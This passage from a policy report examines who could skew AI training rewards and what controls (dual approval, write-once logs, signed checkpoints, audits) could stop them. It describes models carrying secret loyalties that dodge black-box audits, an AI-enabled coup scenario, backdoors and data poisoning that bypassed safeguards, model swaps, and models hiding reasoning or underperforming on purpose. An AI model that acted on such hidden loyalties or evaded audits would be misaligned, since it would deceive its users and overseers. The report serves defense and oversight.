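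## Who gains from controlling the reward

Elon Musk's public complaints about Grok made his interest in its answers easy to see. Most parties with access to a reward channel have less obvious interests. They range from a labeler who might take a bribe to a government that decides which models its agencies may buy. The best-documented pressures are commercial and governmental, and largely public. Covert control for the benefit of one person or state could do far more harm, but concern about it is based on arguments and small experiments.

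### Labelers, staff and vendors

A labeler has little to gain from the model itself, so a bribe is a more plausible motive for dishonest labeling. Mercor pays each contractor an average of about $133 a day, so a company could match two specialists' earnings for a month with about $8,000. Two dishonest specialists were enough in the earlier example of a rare disease. The deterrent is weak because a labeler who gets caught may lose only the last two weeks of a contract. None of the workers' accounts describes such a bribe.

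Employees have better access and more varied motives. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, considers recruits of foreign intelligence services, people with strong political beliefs and people with personal grievances. Criminal law may deter them less than it seems. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers an employee who acts for a foreign government. Prosecutors would probably have to charge other employees under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers someone who corrupts a model using access the employer granted.

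A data vendor could profit if a client paid it to make a competitor's model worse. Hovde puts each leading lab's spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year, so even slightly worse data could waste a lot of a competitor's money. A vendor that sells to several rivals has the access to do this, but it would risk its income from all of them. Hovde considers foreign vendors acceptable as long as they gain more from a good reputation than from delivering bad data for their government. Hovde also proposes requiring foreign investors in American vendors to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for national security risks.

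### Engagement and advertising

Advertising gives a developer a reason of its own to skew the reward. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then grew from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by October.

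Before the test began, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

The technical separation between ChatGPT's ads and its answers looks substantial. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes ad services with their own models and code. A search finds ads that might suit the conversation, a language model selects candidates, and an auction sets the placement and price. The ad appears below the reply, which still arrives if the ad system fails. Advertisers never see conversations and receive only totals such as views and clicks, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). An advertiser would therefore find it hard to reach the reward channel through the ad system.

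The company's income still depends on how much people use the product. For ads that pay by the click,

revenue = conversations × ads per conversation × clicks per ad × price per click

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and shows an ad in a fifth of them. If people click one ad in 100 and each click earns $1, the company makes $200,000 a day. A new reward that leads people to hold 5% more conversations would earn it another $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, even though the answers contain no advertising and no advertiser has asked for anything.

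Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes the same argument for keeping Claude free of ads, including ads shown separately from its answers. Ads would create an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic also expects advertising incentives to expand once revenue targets depend on them. The argument serves Anthropic's interests, since the company competes with OpenAI and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Subscriptions create a milder version of the same incentive, because people tend to cancel services they seldom use.

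OpenAI was already under pressure to increase engagement before it sold ads, as its 2025 target for daily active users showed. Its promise about time spent doesn't cover daily active users. None of OpenAI's announcements about ads mentions an outside check on whether the rewards exclude revenue and engagement.

The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* relays a report that OpenAI employees had discussed having models favor sponsored content in their replies. The company later adopted the opposite principle, that models should not favor it. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users, which could make the boundary between ads and answers harder to define.

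### What hidden steering is worth

Experiments suggest that a recommendation inside a conversation can be worth a lot to a seller. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The experimenters promoted a random fifth of the books as sponsored products. People using the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected if promotion had no effect. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, people chose one 61.2% of the time.

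Most participants noticed no steering, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce its effect. But people may not have ended up with worse books. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that when participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, there was no significant decline in how they valued their choice.

Businesses that build products on someone else's model can steer it through the system prompt, without access to the reward. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, with mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It also found that users could counter such recommendations in 12 models with an instruction of about 30 tokens. A preference trained into the model might be harder to overcome, and users would first have to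 suspect it.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that money would motivate many attacks on a model's training. They leave criminal gangs out of their main threats because stealing a model or holding a company's data for ransom pays better. They do consider a scheme in which an attacker buys a stock and then manipulates investment firms' models to be too optimistic about it. But the attacker couldn't predict how the models would affect trades, would have to time the purchases well, and might attract regulators' attention.

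This reasoning is convincing for gangs but less so for a company with a product to sell. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot which mattress to buy, and a hidden preference changes one purchase in 100. At a profit of $100 per mattress, the manufacturer gains $1 million a year, all of it through ordinary sales. The attack might be cheap if false ratings worked as well on a commercial model as they did in parts of *LLM Hypnosis*.

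The manufacturer could also buy an ad. OpenAI's advertising revenue in late August works out to about $50,000 a year per advertiser. Ads are legal and advertisers can see how many clicks they get, whereas someone who paid for false labels might never learn whether they worked. Hidden steering makes more sense for those who can't advertise where they want influence. During its test of ads, OpenAI kept them out of conversations about health and politics, so a drug company or a political campaign would have had more reason than a mattress manufacturer to look for another way to influence the answers.

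The developer could profit most. It sets the reward weights, so it wouldn't have to bribe anyone or poison any data, and it could sell favorable treatment to thousands of companies at once. Banerjee and Aarne's doubts about financial motives therefore apply much more to outsiders than to the developer.

Customers can leave a developer that does this, as Scale AI's did after Meta's investment, but only if they find out. In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those ads were labeled and appeared below the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to hidden steering. Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, so the customers whose departure would cost OpenAI the most have less reason to object.

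### Governments as buyers and regulators

A government can influence the reward by deciding which models its agencies buy or which services the public may use. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these rules may have to pay for the removal of its system.

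Federal contracts give the order considerable force. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later. A developer could comply by writing a separate system prompt for government customers, or by changing the rubrics for its main model, which would extend the government's preferences to everyone who uses that model. The order allows vendors to show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which needn't reveal a grader's prompt or a reward weight.

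Banerjee and Aarne support procurement rules that require neutrality, along with independent testing to guard against foreign influence and domestic capture. But they warn that people disagree about what neutrality means and that official assessments of it can easily become political. An administration that makes those assessments has a way to punish answers it dislikes, and its successor could use the same contract terms to demand opposite answers.

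China's rules go further and can require a developer to change what its model learns. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power. They must also write clear labeling rules, train their labelers and check samples of the labels. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

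The state also influences who does the labeling. Hovde reports that Chinese developers can be required to use data processed in mainland China, and that the government often helps labeling companies with low-interest loans and cheap office space.

Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political influence the least worrying way to subvert a model, because testers can find it by asking many questions about sensitive subjects. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, but other researchers can run similar tests.

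Removing a bias is harder than finding it. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, so they have trouble tracing a bias to particular examples. Banerjee and Aarne add that training on human feedback can suppress the obvious signs while subtler patterns remain. Both governments have published their rules, so users at least know whose preferences to look for.

### Attackers from outside

A foreign intelligence service might want faults in another country's software, which it could never demand openly. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model in 2028 that inserts security holes only when it recognizes American code. They consider states the most likely attackers because they have large budgets, advanced hacking tools and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. But they think states are unlikely to try to make models less capable until AI matters more to weapons. The risk of exposure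 and retaliation also restrains states. Most preference data and rewards are private, so a foreign service would usually need to recruit an insider or break into the developer's systems.

Organized users can submit ratings without breaking into the system. A political movement could ask its members to prompt a model for answers that support its cause and then approve them. *LLM Hypnosis* is also the main evidence that this might work. The clearest case of an outsider changing a commercial model involved training data rather than ratings. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text allowed users to bypass the model's safeguards.

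An AI grader can't be bribed or deterred by the threat of prison, but its training might give it an aim its developer didn't intend, and its scores might then pass that aim on to the next model. Banerjee and Aarne think models probably can't yet carry out such an attack deliberately, but may be able to soon. The graders that favored turkeys in the experiment were following instructions that people had written.

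### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance the interests of one party, called the principal, while hiding this from others with a right to know. Tom Davidson and colleagues give an influential account of the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). In their scenario, the head of an AI company replaces the employees with AI systems that follow only that person's instructions. Those systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation does the same to the next. The army later buys systems designed by these models, and the company head uses them to seize power.

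The scenario requires AI that can do most AI research, so that few people see how the company trains its models. The models must be able to serve the principal in unfamiliar situations without revealing their secret loyalty, and the army must trust them with weapons. Forethought believed in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because the training would take a lot of technical work.

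Forethought's January 2026 research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* judged that audits of a model's behavior could probably catch a secret loyalty, but expected this to change as models got better at hiding secrets. Banerjee and Aarne agree that models can't yet scheme effectively for a principal. But the automation that the scenario needs is advancing. They cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the programming agent Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025.

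For now, the more often a model's secret loyalty affects its answers, the more its principal benefits and the easier the loyalty is to detect. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 random conversations with a model and can recognize every disloyal answer. A loyalty that affects one conversation in 100 will almost certainly show up. If it affects one in 100,000, the auditor has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but the principal also benefits very rarely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that narrow loyalties in small test models have been hard to find by questioning alone. A more capable model could avoid the trade-off by recognizing the few occasions when helping its principal would matter most, and helping only then.

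*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 research agenda, argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with loyalties that a company discloses. If a developer wrote in its model's specification that the model should favor the developer's owner, customers could object or leave. They can't respond to a loyalty they don't know about, so the paper calls for technical methods of detecting secret loyalties.

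The paper also identifies an advantage for defenders: a secret loyalty serves a particular principal. Auditors could therefore list the likely principals and ask a model matching questions about each of them and about comparable people. A consistent difference in the answers would be worth investigating, although it might have an innocent cause, as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions may have had.

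### Why executives are hard to restrain

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely principals, ahead of government officials, other senior employees and foreign adversaries. Banerjee and Aarne explain that ordinary security works poorly against senior leaders because they can often override controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might expose them. An engineer who adds a covert criterion to a grader's prompt has to hide it from a manager, but a chief executive could order the same change, call it a confidential product decision and choose who reviews it.

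Banerjee and Aarne cite misconduct at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen's is the closest. Despite the risk of an enormous penalty, the company sold diesel cars with hidden software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars passed for years, until outside researchers measured their emissions on the road. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims in the United States.

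There are good reasons to doubt that many AI executives would try to install a secret loyalty. They already have wealth and influence, and could lose both. They would also need help from skilled employees, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. At present, a junior researcher may have a better opportunity, because training staff work directly with data and model weights and attract less attention than executives.

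If AI systems did the training, an executive would need fewer accomplices but could keep the power to override controls. Forethought therefore recommends security that holds even against senior executives. It accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but argues that safeguards could still deter some leaders, who would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

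### The parties compared

In the last column, an incident is a documented event, whether or not the people involved wanted to control a model.

| Party | Possible gain | Access | Main deterrent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and executives | Revenue, political influence, lasting power | Can order changes at any point and override controls | Employees who refuse or speak out; loss of customers; prosecution | Incidents of open intervention; argument for secret loyalties |
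| Staff | Bribes, support for a cause, revenge | Data, graders, reward weights and prompts | Dismissal and prosecution, under partly untested law | Incidents of unapproved edits and sabotage; experiments on steering |
| Labelers | Bribes, support for a cause | Labels and rubrics on the subjects they handle | Loss of a short contract | Experiments |
| Vendors | Payment from a client or a buyer's rival | Labels, rubrics and environments, often for several developers | Loss of repeat orders | Incidents of faked work; experiments on steering |
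| Business customers | Sales | System prompts for their own products | Complaints and consumer law | Experiments with prompts |
| Advertisers | Sales | Ad auctions, with no known access to the reward | Legal ads are easier to buy and measure | Experiments on persuasion; argument about the reward |
| Governments | Favorable answers, control of political speech | Purchasing rules and laws | Publicity, courts and elections, where these are free | Published rules |
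| Foreign intelligence services | Espionage, sabotage | Recruited insiders, hacking, investment in vendors | Exposure and retaliation | Argument |
| Organized users | Influence for a cause | Ratings and conversations | Filters and caps, where developers use them | Experiments |
| AI graders | Spread of an unintended aim to later models | Scores during training | None in law; developers can inspect or replace them | Argument; experiments with graders that people had instructed |

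## Separation of duties: which controls exist and which are missing

An outsider who wants to change a reward usually needs one insider's help, and an executive may need only one obedient engineer. Separation of duties is a standard defense against people who act alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in a catalog of security controls for federal computer systems. The entry, available in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, recommends dividing functions among different people to "reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, staff who administer access to a system shouldn't also administer its audit records. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists the control for moderate- and high-impact systems, where a failure could do serious damage or worse.

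The full catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, also describes dual authorization, a form of multi-party authorization in which the computer carries out a command only after two authorized people approve it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and considering the risk of delay when public safety requires an immediate response. In an emergency, an audited override lets designated staff bypass a control under conditions the organization has defined beforehand, and leaves a record. For example, an engineer on night duty could use one to shut off a chatbot that had begun praising Hitler.

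NIST mentions two classic access policies, Bell–LaPadula for protecting the confidentiality of information and Biba for protecting its integrity. A developer needs both kinds of protection, because it could make its model weights almost impossible to steal and still let any engineer on the training team edit the reward. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the research organization RAND has published a framework for keeping model weights secret, but that no equivalent exists for integrity.

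### One reward weight, from proposal to release

Suppose an engineer wants to raise w, the weight on user approval, from 0.4 to 0.5, which was enough to give flattering answers the higher reward in the earlier example. Under separation of duties, the engineer files a request stating the new weight, the reason for the change and its expected effect. A colleague who doesn't report to the engineer, and whose bonus doesn't depend on user approval, accepts or rejects it. The training program won't start until the settings file records that both people approved the change.

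After training, an evaluation team compares models trained with the old and new weights, using tests it chose before seeing either. If the engineer chose the tests, a flattering model might pass all of them. A release manager then confirms that the model going to users is the one the team evaluated. Security staff who can't edit the training settings keep a log of every step.

A small company could divide these duties among three people. One would propose the change and run the training, another would approve it and evaluate the result, and a third would keep the log and check the release. This is weaker than using five people, because the person who approved the change has some interest in finding that the approval was right.

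The company also has to decide who picks the approver. Suppose 20 people may approve reward changes and two of them are colluding. If the one proposing a change can choose the approver, the pair succeed every time. If the system chooses at random from the other 19, each attempt has about a 5% chance of success, and each failed attempt shows the change to an honest colleague.

Other duties need separating too. The author of a rubric shouldn't approve it, because an author who has slipped in a criterion favoring one airline won't object to that criterion. Labelers shouldn't review their own labels. A researcher who buys a dataset and decides whether to accept it can approve poor work from a supplier who has promised shares in return. Administrators who can edit the log of their own actions can erase the evidence of any of these abuses.

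Separating duties doesn't help much when everyone involved makes the same mistake or serves the same interest. For example, several groups at OpenAI examined the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users before its launch, and the company released it even though some testers had doubts.

### China's rule for labelers and reviewers

Two Chinese national standards that took effect on November 1, 2025 require different people to label and to review within the same task. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers labeling, and its *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) covers AI services offered to the public.

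The labeling standard divides staff into labelers, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who check samples of everyone's work. For manual checks of a finished batch, the organizer must randomly choose labelers who did not work on it. The record of each correction must show both versions of the label, who wrote each one and when. An investigator could use these records to find a reviewer who kept overturning labels unfavorable to one company.

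The standard lists data poisoning among its threats, along with theft and leaks, so it addresses integrity as well as secrecy. One of its sample preference pairs resembles hidden promotion. A user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city, and the rejected answer recommends visiting Nanjing instead.

Two labelers who are friends could satisfy the rule by reviewing each other's work, although the random checks would make this riskier. The standard voids a batch of safety labels only if more than 5% fail the check. The two dishonest disease specialists in the earlier example changed less than 0.04% of labels (fewer than 40 in 100,000), which is far below that threshold.

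The standard also doesn't separate several other duties. It specifies what labeling rules must contain but doesn't require someone other than their author to approve them. It requires detailed logs but doesn't specify who may administer them. It doesn't cover reward weights.

Under the standard for public services, a supplier must give commitments about the source, quality and safety of its data, with supporting documents. The developer must review these and can't train on the data without them. Developers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors. One proposed remedy is fine-tuning, but experiments by Sanderson and colleagues suggest this may leave a backdoor dormant instead of removing it.

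The prefix GB/T in both standards' numbers marks them as recommended rather than compulsory. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are binding, but they don't require separate roles. They let officials demand an explanation of a provider's labeling rules and data sources, and suspend a service in serious cases. Few outsiders elsewhere can demand such explanations about a commercial reward channel. But the Chinese government also wants models to give certain answers, so its inspections can't protect users against capture by the government itself.

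DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard for public services, but that doesn't show they comply with it. It is unclear how far companies rushing to develop new models will follow such standards, according to *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

### What American and European rules cover

Laws in the United States and Europe focus on catastrophic risks more than on labeling. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers must also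 report on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A secret loyalty that could help someone seize power might meet that definition, but a reward weight that made a chatbot flatter its users or favor its owner's other businesses almost certainly would not.

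Plans under SB 53 must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This requirement covers the integrity of the weights, but not of the reward signal used to train them. If an engineer slips a biased criterion into a grader's prompt and a manager approves the training run, the resulting change to the weights is authorized.

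Companies that sign the European Code agree to "protect against insider threats", including models that copy themselves out of the company or commit sabotage. Copying breaches secrecy and sabotage breaches integrity, so in principle the Code covers both secrecy and integrity. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a description of their security measures and of how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The description should include the model's use as a grader, but it could leave out the grader's prompt. Companies that don't sign still have to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

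Delaney and colleagues propose reports that would go further than these rules. They consider an insider or a misbehaving model that poisons training environments or corrupts the AI evaluators used in training. They want developers to report any multi-party authorization for sensitive operations, how they monitor access, and roughly how many people have each kind of access, such as using a model, fine-tuning it or obtaining its weights. A regulator who wanted to know about rewards would also have to ask how many people can edit a grader or a reward weight.

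Their proposal might also miss a change like those at xAI. Updating a system prompt wouldn't by itself require a new assessment, though a developer might mention it in the next quarterly report. The South Africa instruction would have been public well before that report. Quarterly reports are better for checking whether a company has a working approval process than for catching an individual edit.

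### What developers have disclosed

Large developers acknowledge the danger from insiders. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards against malicious insiders as well as outsiders, and Google DeepMind's describes measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that ASL-3, one of its security levels, does not cover sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would take more investment than it had made so far. Delaney and colleagues give the example of employees who work with a foreign intelligence service.

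Anthropic also says in its constitution for Claude that it has internal mechanisms meant to prevent its own official channels from training and deploying Claude in harmful ways. It aims to strengthen them, partly to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. The statement matters because Anthropic is treating itself as a possible source of misuse. But the constitution doesn't describe the mechanisms, so readers can't tell whether they include a second approval for reward changes or apply to senior executives.

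More is public about how Anthropic tests its models. The company has trained deliberately misaligned models to see whether its monitoring would catch them. Before using Claude Mythos Preview internally, it carried out a 24-hour review that included checks for deliberate underperformance. These tests are useful, but they would catch a skewed reward only if it produced behavior they were designed to detect.

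Accidents at Anthropic have also exposed weaknesses in the training process. Delaney and colleagues count at least two incidents in which the company accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much the Mythos Preview incident had changed the final model's reasoning. Nobody has suggested that an insider caused these incidents, but a process that let such mistakes into three models might also let in a small deliberate change.

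Forethought suspects that in January 2026 frontier companies audited finished models but did not reliably prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another. If so, an attacker could train a disloyal copy elsewhere and substitute it for the audited model without using the reward channel. Forethought cites no evidence from inside the companies for this suspicion.

Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet the data for reinforcement learning and other late stages of training less strictly than they vet text from the public internet. Developers know that strangers try to poison public text, but may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

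### Approvals, logs and signatures

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization for changes to training datasets, updates to the filters that clean them, and the release of new models. Changes to graders and reward weights need it too, since either can affect every score in a run. The rule would stop a lone insider or a hacker who had stolen one employee's password.

The main drawback of review is the time it takes. If a team makes 40 reward changes a week and each review takes half an hour, review takes 20 hours a week, and a bored reviewer may start approving changes without reading them. A developer could reduce the work by requiring a second approval only for training runs whose results might reach users. It could also let staff return to an earlier approved version without a second approval, so that they could act quickly in an emergency.

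A chief executive could defeat the two-approver rule by appointing both approvers, or by telling an administrator to give one engineer a second account. Shared accounts create a similar problem because nobody can tell from the log which person used them, which NIST describes as a lack of accountability. The rule would be harder to defeat if one approval had to come from someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an officer who answers to an independent board committee.

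A write-once log doesn't prevent a bad change, but it makes the change hard to hide afterwards. Some storage devices physically prevent anyone from overwriting a record. Software can achieve something similar with a hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny edit to the file produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint, h, also depends on the one before it:

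h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If someone edits entry 3 a month later, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the log. Recomputing that fingerprint would break the match with entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

An executive who controlled the whole system could order staff to rebuild the log from entry 3 onward. Sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening would expose this, but not a change that staff made on another machine and never logged. To prevent such changes, the training program would have to reject any settings from outside the logged system, and someone other than the training staff would have to control that rule.

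The storage required depends on how much the developer records. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving the model, the data batch, the random seeds and other details at every training step, but expect this to create major storage problems. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving it after each of 10,000 steps would take 20,000 terabytes. The reward weights and grader prompts for the same run might fit in a few megabytes, so a developer could record every change to them even if it couldn't store every version of the model.

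A signed checkpoint protects the model itself. A checkpoint is a saved copy from a particular point in training. After evaluating it, authorized staff sign its fingerprint with a secret digital key, and the company regularly checks that the model answering users still has that fingerprint. These checks would expose the swap that Forethought fears and let evaluators confirm that the model they approved is the one people are using.

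Checking a model during training is harder because its weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Repeating the run isn't a reliable check either, since training the same model twice usually gives slightly different results. A signature also can't show that nobody manipulated the reward. If evaluators fail to notice that a model favors one mattress company, they will sign a checkpoint with that preference.

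Signing takes little work, but the company has to protect the key and replace it if someone steals it. An executive who held the key could sign anything. It would help to split the key so that several people must sign together, as long as the executive couldn't replace them all. Banerjee and Aarne also propose signed records of a checkpoint's data sources, training settings and test results. If the settings included the reward weights, an evaluator could confirm that the run had used the approved value of w.

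### Test samples, suppliers and regulators

Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples in the data to test whether the filters catch them. A missed sample may mean that someone has weakened or replaced a filter.

The same idea could protect a reward. A developer could keep a secret set of answer pairs, agree which answer in each pair should score higher, and rescore them after every change to the reward. If the set included the candid and flattering answers from the earlier example, raising w to 0.5 would reverse their order and trigger an alarm before training began. The test is easy to run, but staff would have to keep adding pairs, and it works only for subjects the pairs cover. An executive could ask to see the set and avoid those subjects, or dismiss the alarm as an expected result of the change.

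Banerjee and Aarne also propose that developers ask data suppliers for a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled the data between the labeler and the training run. A vendor could sign the fingerprint of each finished batch, and every company that later handled the batch could add its own signature. If an intruder at the vendor edited a preference label after signing, the batch would no longer match its fingerprint. Such a record would have shown the Beijing developer the three layers of middlemen behind its order.

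A chain of custody can't reveal that a label was false from the start. Vendors might charge more for keeping one, and small subcontractors might not manage it. Labelers already face close monitoring, and a permanent record of their names would add to it. Vendors might therefore use codes that only an investigator could match to a person. Banerjee and Aarne say methods for proving the integrity of purchased data still need research. Even with good methods, an executive could approve an undocumented purchase as an urgent exception.

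One recommended control is to record which model produced each sample of model-written data, because a model can pass hidden preferences through that data to another model built on the same base. A developer that later found a bias in one model could then trace the data that model had written for others.

Secrecy can weaken some of these protections. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams, so that an insider can't design poisoned data to get past all of them. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole process. A grader's prompt, however, should be widely read, because colleagues are then more likely to notice a line that favors a company. A sensible compromise would let many people read the prompts but only a few change them, and would keep the planted samples secret.

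Confidential reports to regulators could show whether a developer uses any of these controls. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting details of insider defenses in a confidential annex, because a public description could help a malicious employee. The annex would cover background checks, security violations, access and the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. A regulator might learn from it, for instance, that 300 people could edit the graders and that nobody had tested the approval system.

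A report stops nothing by itself, and its value depends on whether the regulator has staff who can understand it. Preparing one takes time, and a leak could show attackers how the company defends itself. Executives can also influence the report's contents. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to explain any omissions and give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. This makes it harder to leave something out quietly, but an executive willing to lie could still do so.

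Forethought's preferred defense combines protection against swapped models, audits and a tamper-proof record of all training data. It argues that companies may need to start building these systems well before they are essential. It thinks companies will probably have all three by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering, but they may have only the first two if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In reinforcement learning, a complete record would also have to include the model's answers, their scores and the exact version of the grader that produced those scores.

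### People who don't answer to the executive

An executive can get around most internal controls because the people who run them work for the company. A resident evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, would be harder to get around. With permission to read the reward settings, grader prompts and logs, the evaluator could compare the value of w in a training run with the value in the approved request. Someone who tested only the finished model would have to infer any change from its answers.

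A resident evaluator would be expensive and would see the company's valuable secrets. After years with the same colleagues, they might become reluctant to accuse them. The company could weaken the arrangement by choosing a friendly evaluator, delaying access or ending the contract after an awkward finding. To be independent, the evaluator would need someone other than the company to appoint and pay them, and the right to report problems without asking the company first.

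Employees can reveal changes that no outsider thought to look for. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an ordinary training engineer. It might also not protect an employee who revealed that a manager had adjusted a reward to favor the owner's businesses, because the harm could be too small to qualify.

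Whistleblowers need records as well as legal protection. An engineer's memory of a strange instruction from a manager is weak evidence, but an investigator can check a numbered entry in a write-once log.

### Where the gaps are

The table compares the controls each access point needs with public evidence that anyone uses them. A company may have controls it hasn't disclosed, possibly for good security reasons. The evidence is strongest for label review and weakest for controls on graders and reward weights, and for logs showing who changed them.

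| Access point | Control needed | Public evidence that anyone applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers' instructions | Approval by someone other than the author | Chinese officials can demand an explanation of the rules, but the rules don't require a second approver |
| Labels | Separate labelers and reviewers, with random checks | Two Chinese standards require separate roles; workers for American vendors describe separate reviewers |
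| Purchased data and training environments | Separate buyers and accepters; chain of custody | A Chinese standard requires commitments from suppliers; ByteDance has put buying and acceptance under one department |
| User feedback | Caps for each account; review before training | Google describes human review; major developers' public policies mention no caps |
| Graders and rubrics | A second reader for every change; a signed record of each version | OpenAI describes broad approval of its Model Spec, but not of the prompts its graders receive |
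| Reward weights | Two approvals, with separate staff to judge the result | OpenAI's statements on sycophancy don't specify who may change a weight or approve the change |
| System prompts | Review that one employee can't bypass; automatic publication | xAI publishes many prompts and promised stronger checks after someone bypassed its review |
| Release | Evaluators who can block it; signed checkpoints | OpenAI promised that behavior problems could block a launch; Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before internal use; neither account mentions signatures |
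| Logs | Write-once storage that training staff can't administer | A Chinese standard requires detailed labeling logs, but doesn't specify who may administer them |
| Executive orders at any point | An approver the executive can't dismiss; outside evaluators; protected whistleblowers | Anthropic reports internal mechanisms against misuse of its training process, without describing them; SB 53 protects some whistleblowers |
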